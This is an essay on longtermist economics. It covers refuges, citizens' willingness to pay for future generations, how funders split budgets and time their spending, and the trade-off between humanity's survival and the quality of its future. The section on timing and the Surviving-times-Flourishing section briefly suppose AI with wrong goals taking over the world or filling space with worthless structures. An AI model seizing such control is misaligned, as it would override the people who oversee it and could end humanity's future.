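In *Is Extinction Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, Alexandrie and Eden (2025) divide the share of future lives lost to a catastrophe by the share of present lives lost, as Alexandrie explains in Tremlett's *Summary thread* (2025). For extinction, the ratio is 100/100, or 1. Suppose a nuclear war kills 5 billion of 9 billion people, or 56 per cent, and has a 2 per cent chance of being existential, as Ord's figures imply. If humanity otherwise recovers completely, the expected loss of future lives is 2 per cent and the ratio is about 0.04.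 But if the population stays 56 per cent smaller for ever, the ratio is 1, and preventing the war does as much for the future, per present life saved, as preventing extinction.

Standard economic models do not guarantee that the population would recover after a catastrophe. Of the three models of fertility that Alexandrie and Eden examine, only the Malthusian one, in which scarce resources limit the population, clearly predicts a rebound after a pandemic that leaves buildings and machines intact. None predicts a rebound after a disaster that destroys people, capital and natural resources in equal proportion, because birth rates in these models do not depend on the size of the economy. Nuclear war would leave most land and minerals intact, so it is a poor match for that kind of disaster, but the result still weakens the case for treating nuclear war as a minor longtermist concern.

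### Refuges

A government following cost-benefit analysis would not fund most pure longtermist goods, which improve humanity's long-term prospects but do little for people alive now. The usual example is a refuge, a well-stocked shelter whose occupants could survive a catastrophe and rebuild. Beckstead (2015), in *How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe*, judged that refuges would have an unimpressive cost per life saved but could conceivably be good value per future generation.

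A refuge that holds 1,000 people and costs $1 billion for a decade would save at most 18.5 lives on average if the chance of a global catastrophe is 1.85 per cent. That is at least $54 million per life, so the refuge fails the US government's cost-benefit test by a factor of more than five. But if we also count a trillion future people, and the refuge has a one-in-a-million chance of preventing extinction, it would save a million future lives on average, at $1,000 each.

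It is hard to say whether even one in a million is realistic. A refuge helps only if the disaster kills nearly everyone outside but spares the people inside. *Islands as refuges for surviving* reports that several researchers, including Beckstead, concluded that most catastrophes are either too small or too large for refuges to help. Beckstead adds that existing government and private shelters reduce the benefit of building more. *Isolated refuges for surviving global catastrophes* is more hopeful and suggests sharing the high cost of refuges in space with scientific or commercial missions.

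Some refuges would also protect ordinary people. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Pandemic Refuges* considers how whole jurisdictions, including Western Australia and China, served as refuges during Covid-19. A plan to seal an island's borders during a pandemic protects everyone who lives there, so it might pass a national cost-benefit test while also improving humanity's chance of recovery. But according to *No Place to Hide*, no place on Earth is resilient to every kind of global catastrophe. Australia does best across the scenarios researchers have studied, though even Australia would need international trade.

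### What citizens would pay for future generations

Shulman and Thornley think governments could fund refuges without abandoning cost-benefit analysis, by counting altruistic willingness to pay. This is what citizens would pay to honour a moral commitment rather than to benefit themselves. The legal scholars Eric Posner and Cass Sunstein argued in 2017 that people suffer a real loss when a government violates their moral commitments, and that analysts should price this like any other loss.

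American officials have already considered what people would pay for policies that may never benefit them directly. When the Department of Justice proposed rules on wheelchair access, it noted that the benefits would justify the costs if people who do not use wheelchairs were each willing to pay just pennies for others to have access. It also estimated what Americans would pay to prevent rape when it assessed a rule on prisons. In 1989 an appeals court struck down a government method for measuring environmental damage because it left out the value that people place on wilderness they may never visit.

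Analysts have a reason to be wary of such payments. If I value my neighbour's safety, I may also dislike the taxes she pays for it, so an analysis that counts only my pleasure in her safety will recommend too much spending. Shulman and Thornley reply that this worry does not apply to refuges, because future people will not help pay for them. They add that charities cannot provide refuges on their own, because many citizens would contribute only if they knew others were contributing too, which a government can guarantee.

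If 330 million Americans were each willing to pay $5 a year, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on pure longtermist goods, which Shulman and Thornley think would build extensive refuges. They expect returns to fall steeply here as well, so that a strong longtermist budget would add little more. They may be right, but given the doubts about refuges, the reason could be that refuges achieve little however much is spent on them.

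No one has shown that citizens would pay the $5. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) provide the main evidence for optimism in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, which adapts Parfit's comparison of wars. They asked participants to rank three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Participants who ranked them in that order then said whether the difference was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third. Choosing the difference between the second and third meant finding extinction uniquely bad.

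The researchers randomly assigned people to different versions. One added a reminder that survivors could have a long future, and another described that future as free of war, crime and sadness. The table gives the percentage who found extinction uniquely bad.

| Sample | No prompt | Reminder of the long term | Very good future |
|---|---|---|---|
| British public | 23 | 50 | 77 |
| American public | 19 | 39 | 67 |
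| Oxford students | 37 | – | 77 |
| People whose top cause is existential risk | 86 | – | 95 |

A few sentences about the future more than doubled the proportion of British participants who shared Parfit's view that extinction is uniquely bad. In another version, the catastrophe made people sterile instead of killing them, and 47 per cent of the British participants found extinction uniquely bad. Schubert and colleagues infer that people usually focus on the immediate deaths and forget what comes after. But the study did not ask anyone to pay to prevent extinction, so participants could call it uniquely bad without giving anything up.

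Newer survey results are mixed. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, the median American wanted the world to spend 11 per cent of its income on reducing extinction risk, and guessed that it now spends 2 per cent. The 11 per cent figure is so far above $5 a head that it is hard to interpret as willingness to pay. When the researchers asked another group to rank eight issues, extinction came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of transport and car crashes.

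Changing those priorities proved difficult. The researchers asked some participants to consider a threat to a city of a million people before considering one to the whole world. This lowered the median probability of extinction at which people would make preventing it society's top priority, from 20 per cent to 9.5, but it did not change how they ranked extinction against other causes. Training participants for 10 to 15 minutes to multiply an event's probability by its stakes did not change the ranking either. It also lowered their median estimate of the chance of extinction this century from 12 per cent to 5, an unwelcome result for advocates. Shulman and Thornley are encouraged by environmentalism, which grew from a fringe movement to a major moral priority in about six decades, but that is too slow if AI is as close as many people fear.

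### A limit on what longtermists ask for

Shulman and Thornley think longtermists should not urge governments, in public or in private, to fund more than cost-benefit analysis and citizens' altruistic willingness to pay can justify. In their view, longtermists may still try to persuade citizens to care more about the future, which would raise that limit.

Shulman and Thornley's reasons are partly respect for other citizens' preferences and partly trust. If the public suspects that longtermists would use political power to impose heavy burdens for the sake of people in the far future, it may keep them out of power, which would be worse for both present and future people. Shulman and Thornley compare this to a story of Parfit's, in which a driver will rescue a man stranded in the desert only if the man can be trusted to pay once they reach town. They suggest that longtermists advocate the limit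 now and support laws and executive orders that would build it into government decisions.

Ord agreed with much of the chapter but objected to its calling a strong longtermist policy "democratically unacceptable". He argued that voters elect representatives to pursue ideals as well as interests, and that people admire leaders who saw a moral truth before the public did, as some did over slavery. He added that a policy isn't undemocratic just because it fails a cost-benefit test, since governments often adopt inefficient safety rules. A rule that cost $10 million to save a tenth of a life would, in his view, be wasteful but perfectly legitimate. Thornley agreed that a small wasteful policy is acceptable and that speaking up for future people is not undemocratic. But he defended the word "unacceptable" for policies that cost far more than citizens would pay, both as a multiple and in absolute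 terms. He thinks it would be both wrong and infeasible for a government to adopt them.

Ord and Thornley disagreed more about whether longtermism leads to extreme demands. Most people who think that everyone matters equally, wherever they were born, still put limits on what a government may take from its own citizens to help foreigners. Ord saw no reason why concern for future people should be different. In *The Precipice* he proposed raising world spending on existential risk at least a hundredfold, to more than the world spends on ice cream, with perhaps 1 per cent of world output as a longer-term target. Thornley replied that such moderate views give officials no rule for when to stop spending, because they do not settle how much risk a measure must remove per $1 billion to be worth funding. His complaint is fair when applied to the 1 per cent target, which is about seven times the share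 of American GDP that the $400 billion programme would take.

Ord's most practical worry was that cost-benefit analysis persuades civil servants but bores or repels voters and politicians, who may respond better to an appeal on behalf of their descendants. Thornley answered that the limit applies only to which policies longtermists support, and that they could still argue for those policies by invoking future generations, provided the policies would also pass the cost-benefit test. Ord replied that in that case their views were close.

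Not everyone who works on longtermism would accept the limit. *Longtermist Political Philosophy* (Schmidt and Barrett, 2023) explores the view that we should judge institutions partly by their very long-term effects, and suggests that the case for longtermism may be stronger for institutions than for individuals. No one can make a promise on behalf of all longtermists, and those who promise restraint today cannot bind those who hold office in twenty years. Laws would make the commitment more credible, but a law that caps spending at what today's citizens would pay could be hard to loosen if the risks turned out to be much larger than estimated.

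## How longtermists should respond when others spend more

As governments and other donors spend more on reducing existential risk, longtermists have to decide where to put their own money and time. The basic rule is to fund whatever has the highest marginal value, given what everyone else will spend. Even the most important cause can be a poor use of the next dollar if others have already funded its best projects.

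### Splitting a budget between two causes

Suppose longtermists have $500 million and a choice of two causes. Survival, meaning work that lowers the chance of existential catastrophe, has an importance of 40. A neglected cause that improves the long-run future in some other way has an importance of 1. Other funders spend $1 billion on survival and $50 million on the neglected cause.

Suppose also that returns are logarithmic, so that each doubling of the spending on a cause does the same amount of good. Then

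value = importance × ln(total spending)

marginal value = importance / total spending

With spending measured in millions of dollars, the first longtermist dollar is worth 40/1,000, or 0.04, if it goes to survival, and 1/50, or 0.02, if it goes to the neglected cause. Even after survival has received the whole $500 million, another dollar there would be worth 40/1,500, or about 0.027, which is still more than 0.02, so survival should get the entire budget.

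Now suppose that other funders raise their spending on survival to $10 billion. The marginal value of survival work falls to 0.004, a fifth of what a dollar can do in the neglected cause. Longtermists should move money until the two marginal values are equal. If x is the amount they leave in survival,

40 / (10,000 + x) = 1 / (50 + 500 − x)

which gives an x of about 293. The best split is $293 million for survival and $207 million for the neglected cause. The table repeats the calculation for other levels of spending.

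| Others' spending on survival | Longtermist money for survival | For the neglected cause |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $500 million | 0 |
| $2 billion | $488 million | $12 million |
| $5 billion | $415 million | $85 million |
| $10 billion | $293 million | $207 million |
| $20 billion | $49 million | $451 million |
| $22 billion or more | 0 | $500 million |

If others spend ten times as much on survival, longtermists should move about two-fifths of their budget to the neglected cause. They should not move more because that cause is so small that an extra $207 million multiplies its funding by five, and at that point another dollar there does no more good than a dollar spent on survival.

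If longtermists ignored the rise in other funders' spending and kept their whole $500 million budget in survival, they would get 1.95 units of value from it. Moving it all to the neglected cause would get 2.40, and the best split would get 2.79. The same budget was worth 16.2 units before the rise, so their own money now matters much less. They should still be delighted, because the extra $9 billion from other funders is worth 92 units.

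The comparison between causes matters more than the amount spent on either one. If funding for the neglected cause also rose tenfold, to $500 million, survival should get the whole longtermist budget again. How quickly returns diminish also matters. Suppose marginal value falls with the square root of spending, and the first dollar for survival is again worth twice as much as the first dollar for the neglected cause before the rise. If only others' survival spending then rose tenfold, survival would keep $420 million of the longtermist budget and the neglected cause would get $80 million.

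### How long early work counts

The example treats spending as a single decision, but institutions that neglect a risk today may deal with it later. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 0.2 per cent a year and a longtermist project would cut it by a tenth, or 0.02 percentage points a year. The project reduces risk only until governments would have done the same work anyway. The total reduction is about 0.1 percentage points if they would have done it in 5 years, and nearly 0.6 points if they would have taken 30.

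Some work, such as a catalogue of asteroid orbits, has lasting value, but that does not change the calculation much. If NASA would have finished the catalogue in five years, a donor who finishes it today provides five years of extra protection and saves NASA some money. The value of those savings depends on how NASA uses them.

The alternative is to make governments act sooner. Suppose they will halve the risk when they act, which removes 0.1 points a year. Getting them to act one year earlier is then worth about 0.1 points, whether they would otherwise have acted in year 5 or year 30. That equals the value of the whole direct project in the year 5 case, but in the year 30 case a campaign has to bring action forward by six years to match the project.

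Campaigns often fail, so their value needs discounting. A campaign with a 20 per cent chance of gaining two years is worth 0.04 points on average, so it would still be the better choice if it cost less than two-fifths as much as the five-year project. Longtermists who accept Shulman and Thornley's limit would campaign only for measures that ordinary citizens have reason to pay for.

Nobody knows T in advance, and early work can get most of its value from the chance that institutions never act. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that governments take over in five years and a 10 per cent chance that they do nothing for a century. The project then removes about 0.26 points on average, and nearly two-thirds of that comes from the century of inaction. This favours work that governments have the least reason to take up.

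The timing of the risk also matters. Suppose the risk is 1 per cent a year for the next five years and 0.05 per cent a year after that. Cutting it by a tenth now removes about 0.5 percentage points of risk over the first five years and about 0.1 over the following twenty-five. So even if governments are certain to take over in year 5, the early work will have done most of its good by then. Many people who worry about AI think the risk follows roughly this pattern.

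### Whether other funders pull back

Longtermists' spending may affect how much other funders spend. Crowding out is the fall in one funder's spending caused by another's. In the simplest theory, donors care only about the total a charity has to spend. So if the government taxes them $100 each and gives the money to the charity, they each give $100 less and the charity gains nothing.

Economists have found it hard to test whether government grants reduce private donations, because governments and donors often respond to the same events. After a hurricane, both give more to the Red Cross, so grants can seem to increase donations even if they reduce them. Researchers therefore look for changes in grants that are unrelated to how much donors like the charity.

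Andreoni and Payne (2011), in *Is crowding out due entirely to fundraising?*, used this approach on the tax returns of 8,062 American charities that provided services such as housing, food and job training. A government grant of $1,000 reduced private donations by $727. This happened because the charities spent $137 less on fundraising, which lost them $772 in donations. At a given level of fundraising, donors gave about $45 more to a charity that won a grant. Counting the savings on fundraising, a charity ended up $410 better off for each $1,000 in grants.

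The share of crowding out explained by donors' own reactions, rather than by changes in fundraising, varied with the sample. It was up to 30 per cent when Andreoni and Payne left out some types of charity. They also excluded organisations that never reported any fundraising, so their result is weak evidence about a research group funded by a few large grants.

Evidence from other countries is mixed, as Andreoni (2019) explains in *Do Government Grants to Charities Crowd Private Donations Out or In?* Among more than 13,000 Canadian charities, donations fell by close to the full value of government grants, again largely because of weaker fundraising. In Britain, he and two colleagues studied over 5,000 applications for National Lottery grants, including cases in which a charity won a grant over a rival with a slightly better score. Winning a grant raised a charity's total income, apparently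 by attracting other money. The effect was strongest for charities with incomes under £1 million and lasted beyond the year of the award.

Reviews of the wider literature find less crowding out than the American and Canadian studies do. About two-thirds of the estimates in the meta-analysis *Government support and charitable donations* show donations falling as government support rises, and the rest do not. IZA World of Labor's *Does government spending crowd out voluntary labor and donations?* finds little evidence of crowding out. Some of the disagreement may arise because older studies did not correct for events like hurricanes, which would hide crowding out.

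Longtermists have little reason to worry that a government programme will crowd out donors if the programme is large. In the two-cause example, suppose donors provided the first $1 billion for survival, then all withdrew when governments began spending $9 billion. Total spending would still be $9 billion, and the best longtermist contribution to survival would rise only from $293 million to $317 million.

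Crowding out matters more in the other direction, when longtermist spending leads other funders to spend less. If a foundation buys respirators, officials may decide that they no longer need to. The studies above do not measure this effect, but the table shows how much it could change the best split of the $500 million, assuming that any money other funders withdraw does no good elsewhere.

| Others' response to each longtermist dollar for survival | Best amount for survival if others start at $1 billion | If others start at $10 billion |
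|---|---|---|
| Add 50 cents | $500 million | $374 million |
| No change | $500 million | $293 million |
| Cut 50 cents | $488 million | $49 million |
| Cut 73 cents | $446 million | 0 |

When survival work is badly underfunded, even severe crowding out is a weak reason to stop funding it. Once others spend $10 billion, moderate crowding out is enough reason for longtermists to move most of their money elsewhere. The table overstates the problem if the other funder is also a longtermist, who will probably spend the money they withdraw on something nearly as good.

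Longtermists can also design their grants to limit crowding out. They can require a charity to keep raising money from others, a condition Andreoni and Payne suggest for government grants. Or they can pay for the risky first stage of a large project. According to Andreoni, fundraisers for new buildings often collect about 30 per cent of the target from a few large donors before they announce the campaign. These early gifts reassure other donors that the project will go ahead and that well-informed people think it is good. A successful pilot of an early-warning network for pandemics might persuade a government in the same way.

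### Patient and impatient funders

Funders with the same goal can disagree about when to spend. Longtermists typically don't discount welfare, while most governments and donors care more about the near future. The economist Philip Trammell has studied what happens when patient and impatient funders pay for the same thing.

The case for patience begins with interest rates. People prefer to have good things soon, so they lend or invest only if the return compensates them for waiting. In *Phil Trammell on how becoming a ‘patient philanthropist’…*, a podcast by Wiblin, Lempel and Harris (2020), Trammell gave the example of an investment that returns 6 per cent a year while the cost of helping people rises by 4 per cent. In that case, a funder who doesn't share the general impatience can help about 2 per cent more people for each year they wait.

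Impatient people sell rights to the distant future cheaply. For example, a hundred-year lease on land costs about 90 per cent as much as owning it outright. Someone could buy a plot for $1 million, sell a hundred-year lease on it for $900,000, and so get the use of the land after the lease ends for a net $100,000.

*Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity* (Trammell, 2021) models funders who share one cause. Each has a fixed budget, earns interest on whatever is unspent, and decides only when to spend it. The benefit in any year depends on the funders' total spending that year, with diminishing returns. The funders don't mind who pays and differ only in how steeply they discount the future.

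Suppose an impatient funder has $100 million and discounts future benefits at 10 per cent a year. A patient one has $10 million and discounts them at 1 per cent. Investments earn 5 per cent a year, and returns to spending are logarithmic. A funder acting alone then spends a fraction of its remaining money each year equal to its discount rate. The impatient funder's spending therefore falls by about 5 per cent a year, while the patient funder's would rise by 4 per cent.

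If both have to commit to a plan at the same time, the impatient funder pays for everything until some year T and the patient funder pays for everything afterwards. Let x be the yearly rate of spending at the start, in millions of dollars. The two budgets then require

x × (1 − e^(−0.1T)) / 0.1 = 100

x × e^(−0.1T) / 0.01 = 10

The left side of each equation is the cost in today's money of one funder's plan. Solving the equations gives x = 10.1 and T of about 46 years. By then the patient funder's $10 million has grown to about $100 million.

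| Year | Yearly spending if both funders act impatiently | Yearly spending if the patient funder waits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $11.0 million | $10.1 million |
| 20 | $4.0 million | $3.7 million |
| 46 | $1.1 million | $1.0 million |
| 60 | $0.5 million | $1.7 million |
| 100 | $0.07 million | $8.7 million |

Waiting reduces the cause's funding by about 8 per cent for 46 years, then increases it more than a hundredfold by year 100. The relative advantage of waiting grows as the patient funder's share of the total shrinks, and Trammell proves that this advantage has no upper limit. Spending early would add only a little to a period that already has plenty of money.

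The impatient funder can gain by moving first. If she commits to a plan before the patient funder chooses his, she can spend faster, knowing that he will step in when her money is gone. Her best plan is then to run out after 37 years instead of 46. Yearly spending drops abruptly at year 37, from $1.6 million to $0.6 million, and after year 46 it stays about 8 per cent lower than it would have been. She hardly cares about such distant years, but he does. Near-term institutions are in the same position if they know that longtermists will fund whatever they neglect.

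If the two funders commit at the same time, spending is lowest around year 46. Both would be better off if they agreed to move a little money to that year from years 10 and 80. The move from year 10 would benefit the patient funder and make no difference to the impatient one, while the move from year 80 would benefit the impatient funder and make no difference to the patient one. Small donors can make a similar trade. The patient donor supports the impatient donor's charities for ten years, and then the impatient donor pays into the patient donor's fund for the next ten.

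*Discounting for patient philanthropists* (2020) suggests that a patient funder could also subsidise later spending by less patient partners. The best plan is often to invest everything until the fund is large enough to pay for these subsidies.

Real people may not respond to each other as the model assumes. *Sequential versus Simultaneous Contributions to Public Goods* reports an experiment in which two people contributed to a shared good, either at the same time or one after the other. As theory predicted, the total was lower when they contributed in turn. But people who went second sometimes punished a small first contribution by giving less than was in their own interest, and people who went first gave more as a result. The predicted advantage of going first did not appear. The experiment did not study patience, but it suggests that a government that spends too little on existential risk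 cannot be sure longtermists will make up the shortfall.

A patient funder must also be legally allowed to wait. If the funder in the example had to pay out 5 per cent of his fund every year, it would still be worth $10 million in year 46, a tenth of what he would otherwise have. In 2021 two US senators proposed payout requirements for donor-advised funds, which are accounts that hold money for future giving. These funds held almost $150 billion at the time. In Trammell's model, leaving charitable money unspent can be the rational response to a world that spends too little on later years, whereas the proposal's supporters see it as a loss to charities.

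### When waiting is a mistake

Reasonable evidence supports waiting when the aim is to give money to poor people. *A Simple Case for Patient Philanthropy* compares the long-run return on shares, about 5.2 per cent a year after inflation, with income growth of 2.62 per cent among the world's poorest tenth. If an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone twice as rich, a donation gains about 2.5 per cent in value for each year it stays invested. If the value of an extra dollar falls faster as income rises, as GiveWell sometimes assumes, the gain is only about 1 per cent. A 1 per cent yearly chance of losing the fund, through theft, war or trustees who abandon its purpose, would cancel this smaller gain.

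*A Simple Case for Patient Philanthropy* concedes that no one has comparable figures for existential risk, because nobody has tracked how the cost of reducing it changes over time. There are also several reasons to doubt that Trammell's result applies to existential risk.

His funders have fixed budgets, so the impatient one eventually runs out of money and only the patient one is left to spend. But governments collect new taxes every year. If their spending on a risk keeps growing, a patient funder could wait forever for them to stop.

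A funder who waits also assumes that there will be something left to fund. A steady and widely known risk need not be a reason to spend sooner. If there is a 1 per cent chance each year that everyone dies, investors should demand about 1 percentage point more in interest, which would roughly compensate a patient funder. But if most of the risk comes in the next few years, a fund that opens in year 46 will be too late to reduce it, because by then the danger will have passed or everyone will have died.

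The value of a dollar held for one year, compared with a dollar spent today, is roughly

(1 + r) × (1 − q) / (1 + g)

where r is the return on investment, q is the chance that the critical moment passes during the year, and g is the growth in other people's spending. The last term follows from logarithmic returns, since a dollar does half as much good when others spend twice as much.

In *Broad Timelines*, written in March 2026, Ord gave about a 1 in 5 chance that transformative AI would arrive within five years. By this he means AI that dramatically speeds up science and technology and would be powerful enough to take over the world if it had the wrong goals. His estimate puts q for AI at about 4.4 per cent a year, almost exactly enough to cancel a 5 per cent return. If other funders also increase their spending by 10 per cent a year, a dollar loses about 9 per cent of its value each year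 it goes unspent. If they double their spending in a year, as Coefficient Giving did for AI in 2025, the dollar loses half its value.

In Trammell's example, the patient funder waits because other people's money is running out. On AI, other people's funding is growing quickly, so the best time for a longtermist to pay for survival work is before that money arrives. The main counterargument is that there are too few grantmakers and organisations. If a field cannot spend its money well this year, some of it may do more good next year, even though the field will have more money by then.

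The date when AI becomes dangerous is itself very uncertain. Ord's median for transformative AI was 2038, but he thought it could plausibly take anywhere from 3 to 100 years. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, sharply shortened its forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. The update's unanimous forecast is that AI that could replace the best human AI researchers will arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown.

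Pandemics fit Trammell's model better. In March 2020 he thought patient funders should mostly keep their money invested during Covid-19, because nearly all the damage would come within a few years, and governments and impatient donors would gladly pay to limit it. He thought they should wait until they were rich enough to pay for serious preparation against similar crises, or until a crisis threatened unusually long-lasting harm. Governments did pay for the emergency, but Congress then declined to fund preparation for the next one, which left the kind of gap he expected patient funders to fill.

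### What to do early and what to leave until later

Longtermists also have to decide what kind of work to do first. Ord addressed this in a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project, *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*.

Ord's main reason for delay is what he calls nearsightedness. The further away a threat is, the harder it is to tell what form it will take or how to stop it. Someone who spends ten years on a particular AI safety problem may discover that it was the wrong problem, or that ordinary AI researchers would have solved it anyway. He thought specific research done decades too early could easily be worth less than a tenth of the same research done later.

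Other work loses value if it waits. Correcting a movement's course early wastes less effort, and people who gain skills or organise themselves better early benefit for longer. Growth compounds, and Ord suggested that an hour spent on building a movement could produce a hundred hours of work later. Over 25 years, that would be a return of about 20 per cent a year, far better than shares. He gave no data for the hundred-hour figure, and he warned that growing too fast could change a movement's values or make it collapse. He also noted that some research has stages that each depend on the one before, so it can't all be left until the end.

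Experts surveyed in 2014 gave a median date of 2040 for a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI. Ord concluded that most of the risk was probably at least 25 years away. He recommended spending the next decade mainly on growth, skills and choosing a direction, and leaving most research on specific risks until afterwards.

One early reader replied that a movement needs real research to attract people who want to do research, and that people learn things by trying to solve a problem that they can't learn by planning. Ord had already allowed for some early research for these reasons. Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum, where he also posted the essay, recently disagreed about whether the movement should have put even more into growth over the past decade.

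By Ord's own reasoning, the balance has shifted towards direct work on AI. The decade he set aside for preparation is over, and his current median estimate leaves 12 years instead of 25 or more. Researchers can also study systems much closer to the ones they worry about, so nearsightedness is less of a problem. Ord now adds that AI safety and governance will probably be less neglected later, which makes direct work more valuable today.

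He still thinks people who worry about AI underrate projects that take five years or more, such as founding a research field, training students or rising through a government department. A book takes about five years to plan, write, publish and have an effect. If there is a 20 per cent chance that transformative AI arrives first, the book keeps 80 per cent of its expected value, so it needs to be only 1.25 times as good as a project that has an immediate effect. Someone who puts that chance at 60 per cent should write the book only if it is at least 2.5 times as good.

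## Whether to move effort from survival to the quality of the future

The neglected cause in the $500 million example was imaginary, but MacAskill and Trammell have proposed a real one. In *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025), published by Forethought (a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI), they argue that improving the future humanity will have if it survives is about as high a priority as ensuring that it survives. Part of their argument depends on near-term institutions. They expect people to spend much more on survival as the dangers become obvious, but almost nothing on improving the distant future.

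In *Better Futures*, MacAskill's examples of work to improve the quality of the future include preventing an AI-backed dictatorship, choosing what values AI systems should have, deciding what rights to give them, and agreeing on how to govern space.

### Surviving times Flourishing

MacAskill and Trammell measure value as the difference that intelligent life from Earth makes to the universe. Extinction scores 0. The best feasible future scores 1, and they define it as one so good that we think there is only a 1-in-10,000 chance of doing better. If humanity does not survive this century, the future is worth about 0, so

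expected value ≈ P(survive this century) × P(survive later centuries, if we survive this one) × value if we survive both

Worlds that end a few centuries from now drop out of the formula because they miss nearly all the value that a billion years could hold. MacAskill and Trammell then assume that nobody can change the middle factor today. Multiplying every option by the same number does not affect which is best, so they remove it. This leaves

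expected value = S × F

where S, or Surviving, is the chance of getting through this century, and F, or Flourishing, is the expected value of the future if we do. They count humanity as surviving unless something has all but guaranteed a future within 0.1 percentage points of zero. An AI takeover that fills space with worthless structures therefore counts as a failure to survive, even if the AI keeps some humans alive.

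Suppose S is 80 per cent and F is 10 per cent, which is close to what MacAskill believes. The future is then worth 0.8 × 0.1, or 0.08. Raising S by one percentage point makes it 0.81 × 0.1 = 0.081, a gain of 0.001. Raising F by one point instead makes it 0.8 × 0.11 = 0.088, a gain of 0.008, eight times as much.

MacAskill and Trammell prefer to compare equal proportional cuts in the two shortfalls. S is 20 points short of its maximum, so a 1 per cent cut in that shortfall raises S by 0.2 points and adds 0.0002 to the value of the future. F is 90 points short, so a 1 per cent cut raises it by 0.9 points and adds 0.0072, or 36 times as much. In general, this ratio is

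(1 − F) × S / ((1 − S) × F)

In Forethought's *Introducing Better Futures* (2025), MacAskill makes the same comparison for each problem as a whole. Ending all risk to survival would gain 2 per cent of the value of the best feasible future, the same gain as raising F from 10 to 12.5 per cent.

| S | F | One point of F is worth | A 1% cut in the shortfall of F is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 50% | 1.3 points of S | 1.9 times a 1% cut in the risk |
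| 80% | 10% | 8 points of S | 36 times |
| 95% | 5% | 19 points of S | 361 times |
| 99% | 1% | 99 points of S | 9,801 times |

MacAskill and Trammell think the ratio in the last column is really about 100. Flourishing is the bigger problem by either measure whenever F is lower than S. The ratio grows as governments make the world safer. Raising S from 80 to 90 per cent would increase the ratio from 36 to 81, because less risk would remain to be removed and a good future would be more likely to happen at all.

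Some people think humanity is much less likely to survive. In the comments on *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival*, MacAskill's 2025 announcement of the essays, Seth Herd, who works on AI alignment, argued that putting the chance of disaster below 10 per cent is not credible. This does not weaken the argument much, because even if S is 50 per cent, the ratio is still 9 when F is 10 per cent.

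MacAskill and Trammell also think that saving the world is worth less than it seems, because a world that needs saving is probably in bad shape. Suppose we are equally likely to live in a well-run world, with an F of 19 per cent and a 2 per cent risk of catastrophe, or a badly run one, with an F of 1 per cent and a 38 per cent risk. On average, F is 10 per cent and the risk is 20 per cent. If we prevent a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened, the chance that we live in the badly run world is 38/40, or 95 per cent. The expected F is then only 1.9 per cent, so preventing the catastrophe did about a fifth as much good as we would have estimated from the average F of 10 per cent.

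Making survival more likely could also make the future worse. One reader of the essays pointed out that competition between companies and between countries makes AI more dangerous but has also driven much of human progress. A world under a single authority might be safer but have a worse future.

Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) uses a similar trade-off to criticise Maxipok, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's rule of thumb that we should maximise the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe. Suppose terrorists with advanced bioweapons have a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone. A strong world government would remove that risk but would permanently make civilisation 5 per cent less valuable. Maxipok recommends the world government even though it would lower the expected value of the future from 0.99 × F to 0.95 × F, where F is the value of the future if civilisation survives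 without such a government.

Some readers of *Against Maxipok*, a summary of that essay, thought this was unfair to Bostrom, who had offered Maxipok only as a rule of thumb. One suggested that most ways of permanently damaging the future would reduce its value by over 90 per cent, and so would count as existential catastrophes. If so, Maxipok would usually give the right answer.

### How good the future would be anyway

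The 10 per cent for F is a judgement, and one way to test it is with a gamble. Leaving aside the harm to people alive now, if F is 10 per cent, then an 11 per cent chance of the best feasible future and an 89 per cent chance of extinction is better than certain survival with whatever future we would otherwise get. Anyone who, on reflection, would refuse that gamble probably thinks F is higher.

*Beyond Existential Risk* describes a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion wonderfully happy people, with little suffering, no war and a restored natural world. It concedes that, by ordinary moral intuition, such a world has at least a significant share of the value of the best possible future. If that intuition is right, F could be 50 per cent or more, provided that the share is large and that humanity would probably reach such a world. With S at 80 per cent, an F of 50 per cent lowers the ratio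 from 36 to 4, and an F of 80 per cent lowers it to 1.

Forethought replies that although there may be a limit to how good a world can be, there is probably no limit to how bad it can be, because one can always add more awful things to it. It also doubts that a decent society would naturally improve until it was close to ideal. An immortal dictator might learn what was morally best and not care, or avoid finding out. And if some uses of matter and energy are thousands of times better than the rest, a pleasant future in which no one discovers them would be worth very little by comparison.

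F might even be zero or negative, though MacAskill and Trammell assume it isn't. In the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, one reader expected our descendants to be so unlike us that we should treat the future as neutral on average. Moorhouse, who wrote two of the essays with MacAskill, replied that they had left out bad futures to keep the argument focused, not because they thought them unimportant. If F is zero, survival has no long-term value, and the only reason to protect it is the interests of people alive now.

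The possibility of aliens complicates both numbers. MacAskill and Trammell think there is about an even chance that aliens would eventually settle our region of space if no intelligent life from Earth did. Suppose these aliens would on average use half the resources we would have used, would split those resources equally with us if we met, and would use them as well as we would. Some of what we achieve would then have happened without us, which lowers F from 10 per cent to about 7.7 per cent.

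### Who would pay for a better future

Latent demand is willingness to pay that has not yet led to spending, for instance because people do not know how large a risk is. MacAskill and Trammell estimate the latent demand for survival the same way as Shulman and Thornley. If each American life is worth $10 million, lowering by 0.1 percentage points the chance that everyone in the country dies is worth 330 million × 0.001 × $10 million, or $3.3 trillion. MacAskill and Trammell say only that the figure is over $1 trillion. They don't expect anyone to spend that much, but they expect part of the demand to turn into budgets as evidence of the dangers accumulates.

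Almost nobody would pay to ensure that our descendants make the best use of resources beyond the solar system or, to take another of MacAskill and Trammell's examples, that an AI that kills us all at least goes on to create a somewhat better future. Warnings about such problems would not raise much money, since even people who believed them would have little personal reason to act. MacAskill and Trammell guess that Flourishing is 10 to 100 times more neglected than Surviving, counting both money and labour and adjusting for quality.

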